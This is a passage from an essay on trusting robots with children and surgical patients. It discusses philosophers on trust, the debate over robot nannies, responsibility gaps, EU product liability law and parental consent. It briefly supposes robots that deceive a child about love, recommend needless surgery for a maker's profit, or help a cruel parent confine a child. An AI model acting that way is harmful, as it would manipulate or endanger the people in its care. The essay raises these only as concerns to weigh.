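The largest step is going from an adult in the next room to a neighbour down the road, because the neighbour can't reach a choking child within seconds. The robot would need something close to T4 from its first evening alone, when there would still be little evidence about deaths. Even a year with 10,000 robots and no deaths could not show that they were as safe as human carers, and the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* puts worldwide sales of full-size humanoids in 2025 at about 7,000. The federation adds that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often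 need remote control by a person.

After that, the manufacturer should extend the limits one change at a time. Younger children, a second child, stairs and baths each bring different hazards, so each needs its own fault tree and trial with an adult at home. Bathing a baby with no adult at home should come last, if a manufacturer offers it at all, because parents can easily bathe the baby before they go out.

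## Whether a reliable robot should be trusted with a child or a patient

The fourth premise of the argument from human equivalence is that if a surgical robot and a childcare robot are known to fail exactly as often as people do, they deserve the same trust as a surgeon or a sitter. But equal failure rates don't show that a fault can affect a whole fleet of robots at once. They also leave out a robot's motives, its effect on a child who grows up with it, and who is responsible for the failures that still occur.

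### Relying on a machine and trusting a person

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trust from reliance. People can rely on someone's habits, fears or self-interest, but when they trust someone, they depend on that person's good will towards them, and so risk betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

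Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation in which one person entrusts something she cares about to another. The trusted person usually has some discretion over how to look after it, within limits that both understand. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well, because the parents entrusted him only with the child.

On this account, people can rely on a lift or a ladder but can't trust it. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that there is a second kind of trust, which people can also have in objects. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped asking whether it will hold. If it snaps, she feels something much sharper than disappointment. Nguyen means this to add to accounts like Baier's, not replace them. He also mentions the philosopher Onora O'Neill's objection to Baier that a patient may trust a doctor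 for her professionalism without expecting good will.

Parents who go out to dinner want to be able to stop wondering about the sitter. If a robot's failure rate is proven equal to the sitter's, they have as much reason to stop wondering about the robot. But a surgeon who supervises a robot should keep questioning it, because that is her job.

A robot with human-level cognition would understand that the parents were counting on it and that they had not asked for a purple nursery, but this might not be enough for anyone to trust it in Baier's fuller sense. Some later philosophers, as Nguyen explains, require only that a trusted person treats the fact that others are counting on her as a reason to do what they expect. A robot could meet that condition if this fact guided its choices, whether or not it felt anything. Good will is a stricter condition, and human-level cognition does not guarantee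 it, since a confidence trickster can understand his victims very well and still mean them harm.

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley holds that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, because it has no motives or intentions of the right kind. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, doubts that this matters to patients. He argues that they mostly care whether a system is accurate and consistent, and he compares complaining that it is not trustworthy to complaining that a vintage sports car doesn't love its owner. He is discussing diagnostic software, and grants that the question of trust would be reasonable for a highly developed conscious AI.

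Mainz's answer is convincing for most of an operation, since a patient under anaesthetic gets no comfort from the surgeon's concern for her. Motives still matter in two ways that a failure rate can miss. First, the rate holds only under the conditions tested, while good will is a reason to expect decent behaviour in other conditions too. Second, it leaves out operations that went smoothly but should never have happened. If a manufacturer earned a fee for every gallbladder removed, it could have its robots recommend surgery too often without an increase in injuries.

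For a child, a carer's affection may be part of the care itself.

### The case against robot nannies

The best-known case against robot childcare is Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey's *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010). Their main concern is children under five who spend most of their time with a robot. They set aside the possibility of machines with human-like intelligence, so each premise needs rechecking for a robot that has it.

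Sharkey and Sharkey's central argument is about attachment, the deep tie between a baby and the person who usually looks after her. Its first premise is that children will form relationships with robots. In one study they cite, a small humanoid spent five months in a day care centre, and children between 10 and 24 months old hugged and touched it more than a teddy bear. In another, preschoolers mistreated a stuffed dog 184 times and a robot dog 39 times, though they described the two similarly. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that researchers who run such studies use words like "bonding" more loosely than developmental psychologists do.

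Later experiments support this premise for older children. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012), Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 play with a humanoid robot for 15 minutes, until an experimenter shut it in a closet despite its objections. Most of the children thought it had feelings and could be a friend. In *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (2018), Vollmer and colleagues asked children aged 7 to 9 to compare the lengths of lines. The children were right 87% of the time when alone and 75% when three robots gave wrong answers first. Adults did not conform to the robots' answers. Both experiments were short, and neither measured attachment.

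The second premise is that a baby becomes securely attached to a carer who reads her signals and responds promptly and appropriately. A crying baby may be hungry or bored, or may have caught her foot in a blanket, and a rattle helps only if she is bored. Research on human carers strongly supports this premise.

The third premise is that robots cannot respond in this way, because they can classify a face as sad but cannot understand why the child is sad. This assumes a robot with limited cognition. A robot with human-level cognition could work out as well as a competent adult that a child is upset because her parents argued last night. Sharkey and Sharkey add that adults understand a child's tears partly because they remember their own falls, and a robot would have no such memories. But attachment researchers assess how a carer responds, so a robot that always responded well might be enough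 for a baby. Nobody knows whether it would be, and it would be unethical to find out by having robots raise babies.

The last premise is that children in near-exclusive robot care would suffer lasting harm. Part of the evidence comes from Romanian orphanages, where severely neglected children performed much worse intellectually. The rest comes from Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s, in which baby monkeys clung to cloth-covered dummies for comfort but grew up rocking and clutching themselves. This evidence shows that deprivation is harmful, but not that a responsive robot would deprive a child. Monkeys whose cloth mother swung from the ceiling developed more normally than those whose dummy stayed still, so even a crude form of interaction seems to have helped.

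Sharkey and Sharkey object to an illusion as harmful when it draws a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overestimate the robot. They do not object to puppet shows. A robot that understood the child would not be deceiving anyone by appearing to understand her, but it could still deceive her about love by acting as though it loved her when it felt nothing.

The worry about privacy hardly depends on how intelligent the robot is. A robot could record a child's entire life, and she may tell it things believing it is a friend who will keep them secret. A more intelligent robot would be better at judging when to keep a confidence and when to report abuse, but the recordings would still exist. A human nanny also hears secrets but keeps no searchable recording of them. The manufacturer could delete most recordings within days, though investigators would then have less evidence after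 an accident.

Restraint is the remaining issue. Almost everyone would want a robot to stop a child from running into traffic. Sharkey and Sharkey fear that a robot allowed to do this could also take away her doughnuts to prevent obesity. They attribute the problem to the robot's limited ability to judge what is dangerous, which human-level cognition would largely solve. Parents would still have to decide how much authority to give the robot, as they do with a nanny. Unlike with a nanny, they could do this by changing a setting, but a robot that obeyed every setting could help a cruel parent confine a child.

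### An evening or a childhood

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and ethics, replied in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage* (2010). She expects manufacturers to avoid liability by selling robots as toys or monitors, with warnings that an adult must supervise. She predicts that parents will use the robots much as they use television. Some will overuse them, but robots will mostly add to human care, because someone must always be near enough to handle an emergency.

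Bryson has a different worry, that some children will come to prefer robots because robots are more predictable than people. Such a child may find it harder to bond with her parents and friends, though Bryson adds that she might instead gain comfort and self-worth from a robot. Nobody had tested either possibility. Greater reliability, an advantage everywhere else in the argument from human equivalence, could therefore be a drawback here.

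The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that a couple of hours a day with a robot would probably do no more harm than television. In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010), their reply to Bryson and other critics, they report that almost all the commentators thought exclusive robot care was a bad idea. They also accept Bryson's point about marketing, but think it increases the danger, since parents under pressure at work may gradually leave a child with the "toy" for longer. One pair of commentators thought even short periods of robot care could affect attachment. Petters, Waters and Schonbrot (2010), in *Strange carers*, expected children with part-time robot carers to stay attached mainly to the people who look after them.

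Bryson's reassurance and the Sharkeys' alarm both depend on the robot being limited. Bryson expects robots to add to human care because they could not handle an emergency alone. A robot that failed no more often than a sitter could handle one, so parents could be away all day. Human-level cognition would make each hour with the robot less likely to harm a child, but it would also make it easier to leave the child with the robot for many more hours.

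Parents who accept a robot's cameras could therefore reasonably hire it for an evening if it fails no more often than a human sitter, but that is not enough evidence to make it their child's main carer. An injury count would not include a child who reached school age unhurt but unable to trust people, and such harm might take years to appear. Researchers could look for it by following children whose robot care increased gradually from a few hours a week and comparing them with similar children in human care.

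### Who answers when nobody made a mistake

If a robot injures bile ducts at the same rate as surgeons do, about three in every 1,000 patients having planned gallbladder surgery will still be injured. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that harm from learning machines may leave nobody to hold responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control or foresee, and that the makers and users of a learning machine cannot fully do either. The machine cannot bear responsibility because it is not a person.

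Critics argue that people can be responsible for a robot's act even if they did not foresee that particular act. A dog's owner can know that it bites without knowing whom it will bite. Similarly, a manufacturer may know that its robot will injure three patients in 1,000 and still choose to sell it, and a hospital may choose to use it. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that robots usually act under human supervision and towards human goals, so responsibility lies with the people who direct them. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), thinks existing ways of holding others to account are flexible enough for such cases.

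The same gap can arise with human surgeons. A careful surgeon can injure a duct through bad luck, and then nobody is to blame. But she can still meet the patient, explain what happened and apologize. A robot with human-level cognition could also explain, perhaps better, because it would have a complete recording. Its apology would mean something only if it could regret what it had done. Someone at the hospital should therefore have a duty to meet the patient, and the manufacturer should have a duty to investigate.

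Compensation doesn't require blame. New Zealand's national accident scheme compensates many patients for treatment injuries without proof of negligence. If an injured duct cost $200,000 on average, a charge of $600 per operation would cover the cost of injuries at a rate of 0.3%.

### What European law will do about software

The European Union has partly adopted this solution. Its revised Product Liability Directive keeps the rule that a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product however a company supplies it, including over the internet, and that AI system providers count as manufacturers.

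The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, and many lawyers' summaries still do, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May. Member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law. Only Hungary had done so by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Robots already on the market stay under the old rules, though a substantially updated robot may fall under the new ones.

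Several changes to product liability law could matter to a family with a robot. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale because of an update, a missing safety update or, as Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* notes, the machine's own learning. A hacker exploiting a weakness in the machine does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses.

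Personal injury now expressly includes psychological harm that a doctor has recognised and certified. In 2010, Sharkey and Sharkey thought that the law would hold parents responsible if a robot harmed a child psychologically. Under the new rules, the family might have a claim against the manufacturer. They would still struggle to prove that the robot caused the harm, since many children have emotional problems however they are brought up. They would have three years to claim once they knew of the harm, with an outer limit of ten years, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. A toddler's attachment problem might not be noticed until she was a teenager, so her family's claim could depend on the longer limit.

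The injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. If patients are entitled to expect only what a surgeon achieves, a robot that matches surgeons may not be defective, and the three injured patients in 1,000 may get nothing. All three could win if patients are entitled to expect that a machine will never cut the wrong duct. Which standard applies will matter more to those patients than any theory of the responsibility gap, and courts have yet to decide it.

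Some cases fall outside these rules. If a hospital used a sound robot on an unsuitable patient, national negligence law would apply. An AI Liability Directive was meant to fill such gaps, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in late 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed that month to treat software and AI as products. It expects to report in late 2027.

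Parents also have their own duties. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a British couple who received two-year prison sentences for leaving a 16-month-old alone for up to three hours on about three occasions, though she was unharmed. If they had left her with a robot that could keep her safe, the case against them would have been much weaker. As robots become safer, neglect law will do less to protect children from parents who are rarely there.

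### Accepting a risk for someone else

An adult patient can accept the risk of robotic surgery for herself. For her consent to mean much, she needs to know that a robot will operate, how its results compare with those of human surgeons, and who will take over if it stops. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant. Many patients would want to know about the robot even if the risk were the same as with a human surgeon, and some would refuse it.

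A parent accepts the risk on behalf of a child who has no say. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a woman who had let her nine-year-old niece sell religious magazines in the street, writing that "parents may be free to become martyrs themselves" but not to make martyrs of their children. A child bears the risk whether her parents agree to an operation for her or hire a sitter so they can go out to dinner, but she gets the benefit of the operation, while they get most of the benefit of the sitter.

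That applies equally to human sitters, so it is no special objection to robots. If society lets parents accept a sitter's failure rate for the sake of an evening out, it has no reason to forbid the same risk from a robot. Consent is harder to justify for things a human sitter doesn't do, such as storing years of recordings. A friend who comes to play would also be in the robot's care, so the host parents should ask the friend's parents first.

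Surveys suggest that many people would refuse to entrust a child or a patient to a robot. In early 2012, the European Commission asked people in the EU, for its survey *Public Attitudes Towards Robots*, to name areas in which robots should be banned. The most common answer, given by 60%, was the care of children, elderly people and disabled people, and 27% named healthcare. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults whether they would want AI-based robots used in their own surgery, and 40% said they would. These figures do not show a trend, because the surveys asked different questions in different places. Both surveys are also old for this subject, because they predate the first sales of humanoid robots for homes.

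Neither survey asked people to assume that the robot had been proven to fail only as often as a person, so those who refused may have doubted its safety more than they distrusted a reliable machine. People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Sharkey and Sharkey quote online reviews of a simple talking robot, sold around 2008, that could not move around. One reviewer wrote that it kept her 18-month-old occupied "for hours on end" while she worked. Sharkey and Sharkey could not confirm that the reviews were genuine.

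### When refusing a robot costs lives

Mainz argues that if an algorithm performs consistently better than doctors, all things considered, doctors have an obligation to follow its recommendations. The same reasoning applies to surgery. If a robot injured half as many bile ducts as surgeons do, a health service that refused to use it would allow about 150 more injuries in every 100,000 planned operations. A patient who would rather have a human surgeon has a good reason to refuse the robot for herself, but that preference is a poor reason for a hospital to withhold it from everyone else.

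If the robot is only as good as a surgeon, refusing it costs lives only where there are too few surgeons.

The argument is weaker in childcare, even for a robot that does better than people. On Wrigley and Dreby's figures, about two children die per 100,000 child-years with a sitter at home. A robot that halved this rate would save about one of them. Moving the same children to a childcare centre would save nearly two, if the centres' much lower death rate held for them. Yet few people think parents do wrong by hiring a nanny when a centre has room. Most accept that parents may weigh a very small difference in risk against other things that are good for a child, such as being at home with someone who is fond of her. Parents who prefer a human sitter to a slightly safer robot are making the same kind of choice.
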